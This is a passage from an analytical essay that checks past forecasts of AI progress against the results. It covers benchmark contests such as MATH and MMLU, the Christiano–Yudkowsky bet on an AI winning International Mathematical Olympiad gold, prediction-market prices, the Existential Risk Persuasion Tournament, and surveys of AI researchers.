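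This is plausible, and his own case fits it. He was far too pessimistic in 2021, when he was reacting to other people's numbers, and did well in 2022, when he spent an hour on the question with his group. But the later question was also easier, because Minerva had already shown that scores on MATH could rise quickly, and a forecaster had to judge only how much further they would rise in a year. Nobody has compared the same experts' casual and formal forecasts of the same result, so it is hard to separate the effect of effort from that of better information.

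Making a formal forecast is clearly not enough by itself, since Hypermind's forecasters also gave probability distributions for money and missed MMLU twice. Practice with probabilities may also matter. For June 2024, Steinhardt's median forecast on MATH (80.7%) was almost the same as that of the tournament's AI experts (80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributed the difference to having practised more, because beginners usually make their ranges too narrow.

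### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

A published ruling on the contest's last two rounds is hard to find, but the original MATH forecasts had proved too low long before their deadlines. The questions were about the highest score reached *by* each date, so the answer could never fall. The June 2023 score of 69.6% was already above the forecasts of 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025.

Metaculus users' forecasts after Minerva were much closer. Their July 2022 medians for MATH were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025, and for MMLU they were 88% and 93%. A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. If Steinhardt's contest accepted the same score, the Metaculus median for June 2025 was at least 7 points too low. That is a modest error for a forecast made three years ahead, whereas the original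 Hypermind forecast would have missed by 43 points.

The exact result for 2024 may depend on whether a score counts when the model can run programs. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. In the comments on Steinhardt's post, one person argued that this shouldn't count, because the original competitions ban calculators and a program can solve some of the problems by trying every possible answer. Another found nothing in the Metaculus rules that excluded it. If it counts, the best score passed the 2022 median forecast for June 2024 ten months early.

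## Who expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with 4.5 hours each day. They have to write proofs, and a correct answer without one earns at most 1 of the 7 points for a problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explained shortly before the 2025 contest that about the top 8% of contestants win gold. The score needed for gold therefore depends on how everyone else does. Contestants had needed five complete solutions in seven of the previous ten years and four in the other three.

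In July 2025 two AI systems each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced his company's result on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered, so the contest's graders marked its solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each proof and agree on the score, according to Wei's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Both systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

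A year earlier, DeepMind's programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that experts first had to translate those problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. The programs also needed two to three days.

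Unlike the milestones in Go and protein structure, this one had a long public record of forecasts with probabilities.

### The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known forecasts came from an online argument in November 2021. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought large jumps could come at any time. Christiano was frustrated that both of them kept interpreting past surprises as evidence for their own views, so he asked Yudkowsky for predictions they could check later.

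Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how soon AI would win an IMO gold medal. Christiano thought it was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess was that in five years programs would solve about 10% of the problems on the contest's shortlist, excluding geometry and a type of inequality that machines handle well. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano gave a gold medal in 2024 about a 1% chance, soon raised that to 2%, and put the chance by the end of 2025 below 4%.

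Someone then pointed out that Metaculus users gave the milestone about an 8% chance of happening by 2025 and a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky said his own probability was "at least 16%", and that he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher.

Christiano had been relying on his memory of the 2008 contest, in which he had competed. He then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and asked whether a very impressive theorem-proving program could have won gold in each. He thought it unlikely in four, tough but possible in four, and quite imaginable in two. He had underestimated how often solving four problems was enough for gold. He raised his forecast for a gold medal to 8% and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any contest from 2022 to 2025.

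In February 2022, after OpenAI reported a program that had solved two IMO problems, Christiano restated both men's forecasts in public and proposed a stake. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit. The figure comes from the ratio of their probabilities:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI won gold, Christiano would get log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. If he won seven similar bets and lost an eighth, he would still be slightly behind. He invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would have increased Yudkowsky's potential gain. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

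One bit means that someone who trusted the two men equally before should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much weight as Christiano's. A reader objected that this was far too much, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

### Did the result meet the terms?

The two men forecast slightly different events. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had written about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", tested on past problems that the AI hadn't seen. A model from October 2025 that solved that July's problems might have satisfied Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's. It would also have been hard to show that nobody had trained the model on the solutions, which go online within days.

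This mattered on Manifold, where users bet play money on future events. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and its traders argued about the wording for months. In a 2025 comment there, Christiano explained how he would judge the result. The AI had to stay within the time limit, partial credit wouldn't count, and the company couldn't adjust its system after seeing the problems or report the best of a hundred full attempts. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He said he would have given the looser version about a 10% chance.

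The difference hardly mattered. Google's system solved five problems completely within the time limit, and the contest's graders confirmed the solutions. Outsiders can't check everything on Christiano's list, because the graders reviewed only the solutions, not the system that produced them. But he had promised to give the benefit of the doubt to any attempt made within a week of the contest, and both companies announced their results within a week of the second exam.

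Yudkowsky therefore earned one bit more than Christiano for giving a gold medal twice the probability. His Brier score is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71, and Christiano's is (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, because both men had thought a gold medal unlikely.

Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem did much better. Under his rule for choosing that problem, it was normally the sixth, but in 2024 it was the third, because the third was about combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and the sixth was algebra. AlphaProof solved the sixth that year, which almost no students did, but failed on the third. In 2025 the sixth problem was again the hardest, and neither company's system solved it. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this event, so it can't be used to compare the two forecasters.

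### What they relied on

Christiano knew more than Yudkowsky about the current systems. He planned to forecast by drawing "straight-ish lines" through the published results of theorem-proving programs such as OpenAI's GPT-f. Yudkowsky said he hadn't glanced at those results. He suspected that one good idea could bring a breakthrough in theorem-proving, as combining neural networks with tree search had in Go, and added that the idea might already be in "any of a thousand papers I haven't read".

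Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could usually rule out an achievement more than about two years ahead. He argued that people who say something won't happen in the next five years are right in most years, because it happens in only one, but that they often keep saying so until shortly before it happens.

In this case, then, the person who had read less made the better forecast. This is only weak evidence against close reading, because Yudkowsky didn't derive 16% from his general view. He took the Metaculus figure and doubled it. His view told him that the figure was too low, but not by how much. (The Metaculus figure was also for a harder task, since its question required the AI to be open-source.)

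Christiano's explanation, in his 2025 comment, is mostly about mathematics contests. He thinks he overestimated the difficulty of a task in his own field, which he calls a classic mistake. He notes that he raised his forecast within a week just by looking at old problems, without seeing any progress in AI. He points out that Yudkowsky had picked the subject where they disagreed most. But he acknowledges that progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

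He had expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a year when 28 points were enough. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. Those expectations fit AlphaProof's 2024 result quite well, as well as the failure on the sixth problem in 2025. But he didn't expect a language model to win gold without solving a hard combinatorics problem.

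One person who replied to Christiano in 2022 came closer. He had won a silver medal at the IMO and had recently served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest. He argued that gold was much easier for an AI than the hardest problem, so probabilities of 8% for gold and 4% for the hardest problem were too close together. He wrote that programs could probably already solve most geometry problems, and he gave better than even odds that AI would solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. With a set of problems like that of 2015, he thought a specialised AI might score 35 points while still being far from able to solve the sixth. In 2025, two AIs scored 35 points without solving the sixth problem, though they weren't specialised. He gave no overall probability for gold, so his forecast can't be scored against Christiano's.

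### How the markets moved

The Manifold market began close to the right answer, perhaps by accident, since a few people betting play money can easily produce a strange price. An early trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40% because it seemed far too high. Even 40% was more accurate than Yudkowsky's forecast, and much more accurate than the 2.3% from superforecasters and 8.6% from AI experts in a 2022 tournament.

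The price later fell. Google's Minerva beat the forecasts for the MATH benchmark in June 2022, and a trader then posted Jacob Steinhardt's report on it to the market's page, but it is hard to find out how the price responded. By the spring of 2024, programs that combined language models with geometry solvers could solve 27 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, slightly more than an average gold medallist, but many traders were still doubtful. According to the market's page, the price rose 20 points when an article about DeepMind's silver-medal score was published early and withdrawn, and another 30 points at the official announcement in July 2024. Soon afterwards the price was 69%, so it had probably been around 20% before the news.

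| Date | Recent public results | Price of gold by end of 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reach silver | 69% | 0.10 |
| Autumn 2024 | OpenAI's reasoning model o1 | about 70% | 0.09 |
| January 2025 | Its successor, o3 | 85% | 0.02 |
| 17 April 2025 | Language models fail a US Olympiad | 80% | 0.04 |
| 7 June 2025 | Google's Deep Think solves a harder US problem | 58% | 0.18 |
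| 12 July 2025 | None | 45% | 0.30 |

The April and June prices come from lists of related questions beside Manifold's question *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

The market's forecast grew steadily less accurate for six months and was least accurate just before the contest. In January, a trader had correctly predicted that "probably a couple labs will get Gold this year". Others had good reasons for doubt. In the spring, a commenter on Manifold reported that leading language models had scored under 5% on the USAMO, an American contest similar to the IMO. DeepMind had said little about AlphaProof since its silver-medal score, and the program had taken up to three days on problems that students had to solve in hours.

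Part of the fall may have been unrelated to AI. According to Manifold, Christiano confirmed in January that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, which ruled out a late win on an old set of problems. A stricter market, limited to the 2025 contest from the start, stood at 68% in April and 45% in June, 12 or 13 points below the main market each time. Some traders in the main market were probably still allowing for the chance that the judges would be generous.

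Many of those who expected gold were wrong about the method. They expected a specialised program like AlphaProof to win, perhaps with a language model as one part. One wrote in the spring that language models "were never the most likely avenue". Feng-hsiung Hsu's forecast for Go was also more accurate about the date than the technique.

In a real-money market with almost the same title, by contrast, "Yes" shares ended up selling for a tenth of a cent. *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* quotes the market's rules, which relied on two official challenges, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, to show that an AI had won. The first required the AI to be open-source. Someone who correctly expected the July result could therefore have lost nearly all the money they bet on "Yes."

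The forecasts on Metaculus are hard to score for a similar reason. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which opened in March 2021, is about open-source systems, and neither of the July winners was open source. In November 2021, the median forecast was 2039. By October 2024, after the silver-medal result, it was July 2026. On 4 July 2025, it was 21 June 2026, and the median on a separate question about publicly available language models was 10 January 2026. Users had moved their forecasts about 13 years earlier in less than four years, so the 2021 median was almost certainly much too late for any kind of AI.

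### A $500 bet

In early 2023 another forecaster bet Michael Vassar $500 at even odds that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. The terms followed the Metaculus question but left out the open-source condition. The forecaster said the bet meant he put the chance above 50%, which gives him a Brier score below 0.25. Christiano made his forecast more than a year earlier, before Minerva and ChatGPT, so he had less evidence.

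The bettor's explanation drew on his knowledge of particular systems. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by playing against itself. He thought AI could learn mathematics the same way, because a computer can check a formal proof just as it can check who won a game. It still needed an equivalent of AlphaGo's policy network to suggest sensible steps in a proof, and language models now seemed good enough for that. He expected that adding a better search method would be enough.

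AlphaProof fits this description well, and after its silver-medal score he wrote that he would very likely win. The 2025 systems fit it less well because they wrote their proofs in ordinary language, though Google's explored several solutions in parallel before answering. Although his is only one bet, it is still the best example here of someone using technical knowledge to make a forecast, giving a reason and putting money behind it.

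### Were the 2025 problems a weak test?

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI published his forecasts just before the contest. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result for it, which Google didn't. He gave a 60% chance that some language model would solve at least three problems, which happened. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest of each day, or find a clearly creative solution. Both companies' models solved problem 3, so this forecast, taken literally, has a Brier score of 0.90.

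His defence is that the problem was unusually easy. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the six 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50. The 2025 set therefore had almost no problems of intermediate difficulty, between those AI could be expected to solve and the one far beyond it.

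AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google had announced in May that Deep Think could solve a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when researchers gave it several attempts and had it choose from its own drafts. Epoch AI therefore concludes that the medal revealed little about new abilities. It credits the companies' models with greater reliability, because they could submit only one solution per problem and their five solutions contained no logical errors.

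I think this is mostly right about abilities, but no single system was known to have all of them. No publicly available model solved problem 1, the easiest for people, because it needed some spatial intuition. The winning models used paragraphs of algebra instead. A forecaster in June had to judge whether one model could solve geometry, algebra and combinatorics problems over the same two days without a mistake. At 35 points, losing one more mark would have meant missing gold.

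The choice of problems also suggests that the low market price of 45% may have been a fair estimate before anyone had seen them. With two hard problems, as in a normal year, these models might have solved only four of the six, which was enough for gold in only three of the previous ten years. But the easier problems helped the students too, and probably raised the score needed for gold.

Epoch AI's argument matters more for what the bet was supposed to test, which was the chance of a "hard takeoff", a sudden acceleration in AI. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his estimate of that chance from 30% to 50%, but that he would change his mind less if an AI won in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened. AI went from silver to gold in a year, on problems not much harder than those it could already do, which looks more like the steady progress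 Christiano expected than the jumps Yudkowsky expected. The pace was still much faster than Christiano had expected in 2021.

People disagreed afterwards about how surprising the gold medal was. One commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* wrote that the result "was obviously going to happen", and another replied that the market had been at about 40%. The first then said he had bought shares at about 20%. Wei, by contrast, recalled that his PhD adviser, Steinhardt, asked him in 2021 to forecast the best MATH score by July 2025. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The medal surprised even many researchers at OpenAI, according to a colleague whom Willison (2025) quotes.

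### What surveyed researchers expected

In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about the Putnam, a six-hour contest for university students in North America, but not about the IMO. The Putnam has 12 problems worth 10 points each. In 2025 the median score among 4,335 students was 2 and the best was 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

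Levermore (2023) lists the median answers for when AI could feasibly win the Putnam. Respondents gave a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 35 years (by 2051) and 90% within 55 years.

On 6 December 2025, an official proctor gave the start-up Axiom the problems as each half of the contest began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how its program, AxiomProver, went on to prove all 12 in Lean. If this counts, the median forecast was about 25 and a half years too late. The result also came more than five years before the date by which researchers had given it a 10% chance of happening, so it was a surprise even given their wide range of dates.

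The result from Axiom's program may not count as a win, since the program finished only eight problems within the exam time. Those eight would earn at most 80 points, well below the best student's score. But the survey asked when a win would be feasible, and the other four problems needed only more computing time. At least two other systems have since solved all 12 problems, and *LEAP* (2026) reports that one of them took 822 minutes in total, compared with 2,682 for Axiom's. Even if a strict win had taken until 2027, the survey median would have been 24 years late.

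Metaculus users came much closer than the researchers surveyed in 2016, but they were forecasting much later, after AI had won gold at the IMO. The researchers answered before anyone had built a language model that could do mathematics. In November 2025, the Metaculus users' median date for a perfect Putnam score was 10 March 2028, according to the related questions beside qumeric's *AI wins IOI gold medal* (2022). They gave a 25% chance of a perfect score before mid-April 2026. AxiomProver solved all the problems less than three weeks after that forecast.

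## Did experts beat superforecasters when both answered the same questions?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison than the one between the researchers surveyed in 2016 and the Metaculus users of 2025. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions about threats to humanity, including some about AI milestones. The specialists gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI advances that later occurred, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's subjects.

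### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, led the research team. In its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team invited volunteers to answer some questions about their views on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as typically people who worked on these issues in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. The tournament's subjects included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

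There were 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering the question about an AI catastrophe, so the two totals are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and some AI questions had far fewer of them. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports that nine gave a date for one kind of advanced AI. Five forecast whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so the median for that question is one person's forecast.

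Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The merged groups debated the questions again, and everyone submitted new individual forecasts. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, whereas the 2016 expert survey took 12 minutes.

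The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good written explanations. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, because nobody could check the outcomes soon enough to pay anyone. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored well if they guessed correctly. There is some evidence that people who are good at this are also good at short-range forecasting.

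*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of debate, neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views on the largest risks. The superforecasters came to agree more with one another about the date of advanced AI, and the standard deviation of their median estimates fell by 38%. Among the AI experts it rose by 35%, but there were only nine of them, so one or two could have caused the whole increase.

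### Four AI results

Four of the AI questions have resolved. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
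| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A probability for a benchmark score is most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since nobody forecasts that the best score will be exactly 89.5%. This reading fits the AI experts' final forecast for MATH in 2024. Steinhardt reported a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, which imply very roughly a 20% chance of a score of 90% or more.

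So it matters a lot which score the organisers accepted. Metaculus accepted 94.8% for its own question about the MATH benchmark, and the experts had given a score that high only about a 5% chance.

On this reading, the three scores fell between the experts' 56th and 79th percentiles and between the superforecasters' 79th and 93rd. The experts somewhat underestimated the scores and the superforecasters clearly underestimated them more, but no score exceeded either group's 95th percentile.

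The benchmark probabilities also favor optimists. Someone certain that every score would be 100% would have given a 100% chance of a score at least as high as the actual one each time, despite being wrong. So the averages in the table are only a rough guide to accuracy.

The Olympiad forecasts are easier to score because the question has a yes-or-no answer. The experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, both very poor. On a logarithmic score, the experts did about 1.9 bits better than the superforecasters. The experts' 8.6% was close to Christiano's 8%. When asked for a year, the experts expected gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, so they were five and ten years too late, respectively.

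The experts did better on all four questions, but the results are not independent. A better language model usually scores higher on all three benchmarks, and the two systems that reached gold in 2025 were also language models. Anyone who expected language models in general to improve quickly would have done relatively well on every question in the table.

### The preprint that superforecasters missed

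By chance, the first round of the tournament tested how much knowing about a recent paper helped forecasters. Google's Minerva raised the best MATH score from 6.9% to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. The median first-round forecast came in July, so many participants answered only days or weeks after the result was published.

In that round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, which was 5 points above a score Google had just published. OpenAI passed 55% within a year. The AI experts' first-round forecasts were much higher.

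Steinhardt, who compared the two rounds, thinks the superforecasters' forecasts were low because they failed to predict Minerva. He suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it in time. Some superforecasters may also have run out of time to update their answers. The tournament began in June, so some people probably submitted a forecast before Minerva came out. The group figures combine those forecasts with ones from July, when an expert who gave a high forecast may only have been reporting Minerva's jump rather than predicting it.

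By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal. In the first round they had given less than a 5% chance to any score above 55%, so the 9.3% in the table must come from a later round. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's report on the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. A published score evidently persuaded them more than months of argument about whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

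Even after everyone knew about Minerva, the experts' final probability for the MATH result was more than twice as high as the superforecasters', and for MMLU and the Olympiad it was more than three times as high. So missing Minerva seems not to have been the superforecasters' only problem. The experts either knew other useful things or were generally more optimistic about AI. The four results don't show which, because AI did better than both groups expected every time. A benchmark on which AI had progressed less than expected would have been a much better test.

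### Were the experts close readers?

The organisers chose experts for their work on a subject, not for how closely they followed new papers. An expert at a think tank may know a lot about AI policy but very little about recent benchmark scores, while a superforecaster may read machine learning preprints every day. To find out whether reading new papers helped, the organisers would have had to ask participants what they read and compare readers with non-readers within each group.

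The AI experts were also an unusual sample of AI researchers. They had agreed to spend dozens of hours on a tournament about existential risk, which probably appeals to people who already expect AI to become very powerful. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. Either view would push a person's forecasts for MATH or MMLU up or down, even if they had never read a benchmark paper.

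At least one participant had inside information. The forecaster who skipped Hypermind's MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score also took part in this tournament, and says he skipped its MMLU question too. The group was so small that a few insiders who answered anyway could have moved the median, though there is no sign that this happened.

### Why the experts' lead disappeared

Experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters had nearly identical scores on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. (Other descriptions count 59 questions in total, probably because many asked for forecasts at several dates.) The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that gap is like moving from the 50th percentile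 to the 57th.

The four AI questions are only about a tenth of those that have resolved, and the experts did worse on some of the others. Both groups forecast the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

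The experts on hydrogen were presumably not the same people as the experts on language models, but both groups expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate, because AI progressed quickly, and the climate experts less accurate, because hydrogen and carbon capture didn't. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. If so, some of the AI experts' success came from working in a field that happened to move fast.

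Many of the remaining questions could hardly show which group forecast better. Suppose experts give a nuclear incident a 3% chance, superforecasters give it 1%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.0001, which are practically the same, although the experts thought the incident three times as likely. A few dozen questions like this would produce a tie even between forecasters who disagree strongly.

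The institute also put questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. The tie therefore doesn't mean that everybody was guessing.

### Did simple rules also win on AI?

Individual participants, however, did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't occur, or about quantities that change slowly, so it was easy for the rules to be accurate.

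The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. A median works well when people err in different directions, because the errors partly cancel. On the AI questions most people erred in the same direction, so the medians for Olympiad gold were still years too late.

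The institute's summary doesn't include the two rules' results on the AI questions alone, but a rough check is possible. The no-change rule clearly failed on the best-documented ones. It would have predicted that the MATH and MMLU records would stay at their June 2022 levels, but a year later both were already about 19 points higher. For the Olympiad, the rule implies a 0% chance of a gold medal, which gets a Brier score of 1, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.95.

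Trend extrapolation is harder to judge because its forecast depends on the day it is made. In mid-June 2022, the best published MATH score had not risen since the benchmark came out, so extrapolation would have predicted about 7% for 2024. Two weeks later, after Minerva, a straight line at the average rate of improvement since 2021 would have passed 100% before the end of 2023. Capped at 100%, this forecast is about 5 points from the 94.8% that Metaculus accepted, while the experts' median of 80% is about 15 points away. If the right score for the tournament was closer to 90%, the two forecasts were about equally far off.

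Extrapolation could therefore match the AI experts on MATH, and perhaps beat them, but only if the forecaster had seen a preprint that was a few days old. Extrapolating from data from a month earlier would have produced one of the worst forecasts in the tournament. Extrapolation works well for quantities that statisticians update every year, such as the price of hydrogen. On a young benchmark, where one paper can raise the record sevenfold, forecasters have to read the papers to know the trend. The Olympiad had no series of AI scores to extrapolate from.

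### Forecasts for later dates

Most of the tournament's AI forecasts are still open. Participants forecast when a system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among the nine AI experts who answered. In their written explanations, teams that expected a long wait mentioned a possible shortage of training data and the poor record of earlier AI forecasts. Some also thought Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. But the Metaculus median from July 2022 for the best MATH score in 2024 was closer to the result than the AI experts' final median, which was slightly lower.

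The institute checked whether forecasters' accuracy so far was related to their views on long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. But that measure covers all 38 questions, so a person who was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen would look average. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might better indicate whose AI forecasts to trust, although there are very few of those questions.

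Reciprocal scores don't settle the matter either. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and within each group the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. On the four AI results, superforecasters made worse forecasts than experts despite their higher reciprocal scores.

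The experts' long-range answers had problems of their own. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median 15% chance that by 2070 the world economy would have a year in which it grew to more than 115% of its previous peak. For the same thing by 2100, their median was 5%. An event can't be less likely to have happened by the later date. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a much smaller scale, with 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. (Only the first question called this "transformative AI", and nobody was paid for accuracy in this survey.)

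The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including the question of whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by then, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. The experts will gain about 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he does, more than they gained from the Olympiad question, and will lose about 0.12 bits to them if he doesn't.

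## How accurate are expert surveys and forecasting platforms over many questions?

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament all depended on language models, so they can't show how good a group's forecasts are in general. Larger sets of forecasts are available. In 2016, AI researchers gave dates for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Metaculus users have forecast more than 150 AI questions whose answers are now known. On average, both groups did better than someone who always says 50%, but that is easy to beat. Both averages also combine areas where the group predicted progress much too late with areas where it predicted progress too early.

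### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers answered the survey. Each got four of the 32 tasks at random, so only about 44 people considered any one task. The organisers also split people between two forms of the question, so each published median is based on roughly 22 answers.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. They kept 32 task questions identical in those two rounds, and in 2023 each task got about 250 answers. The 2023 round added researchers from four more conferences and journals, but their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two venues, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain much of the change between the rounds.

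### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the 2016 survey, as in 2023, half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and half gave the probability that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. People who give probabilities tend to expect later dates, even though the organisers assigned respondents at random and the two halves should therefore roughly agree.

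The gap between asking for years and asking for probabilities can be very large. One task was to beat human novices at half of all Atari video games after only 20 minutes of practice. According to the medians AI Impacts published for 2016, people who named years thought this was 90% likely within 10 years, while people who gave probabilities thought it was 40% likely.

The effect does not appear in every task. For 15 of the 32, the first group put the 50% date exactly 10 years away, so if the two groups agreed, the second group would have given about a 50% chance within 10 years. Its answer was lower for seven of these tasks, the same for five and higher for three. Levermore checked ten tasks himself and also disputes that the effect is consistent.

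Across all 32 tasks, though, the people who gave probabilities expected about 13 to be feasible by the middle of 2026, while the people who named years expected at least 18. Anyone who scores the survey has to choose one of these forecasts or average them.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore checked the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He used only the answers from people who named years, because the other group's shortest deadline was still more than three years away. "Feasible" meant that a lab could do the task within a year, so he looked at what researchers had expected to be feasible after 5.5 years and allowed one more year for somebody to do it publicly.

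He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9, so they were almost exactly right about the overall pace.

For the Brier score, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey. If researchers thought a task had a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, their forecast for 5.5 years counted as 10%. (He rounded anything below 10% up.) This leaves 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one, winning the World Series of Poker, at 90%. The average is easy to reproduce from his table:

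(6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 19 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

The first term accounts for about 70% of the total penalty. It comes from six tasks that were achieved despite a rounded forecast of 10%, including writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it makes little difference to this score. Reading each probability off a straight line between the survey's dates instead gives 0.22.

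He also calculated how the researchers would have scored with different dates. If every task had been 1.5 times as far away, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ). If every task had been closer by the same factor, it would have been 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. He concluded that the researchers were pretty accurate and that people should be more doubtful of estimates outside this range.

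The rounding matters here. With straight lines, the scores are about 0.23 for the later dates, 0.22 for the actual dates and 0.25 for the earlier dates. The actual dates still do best, but the order could change if a few rulings were different.

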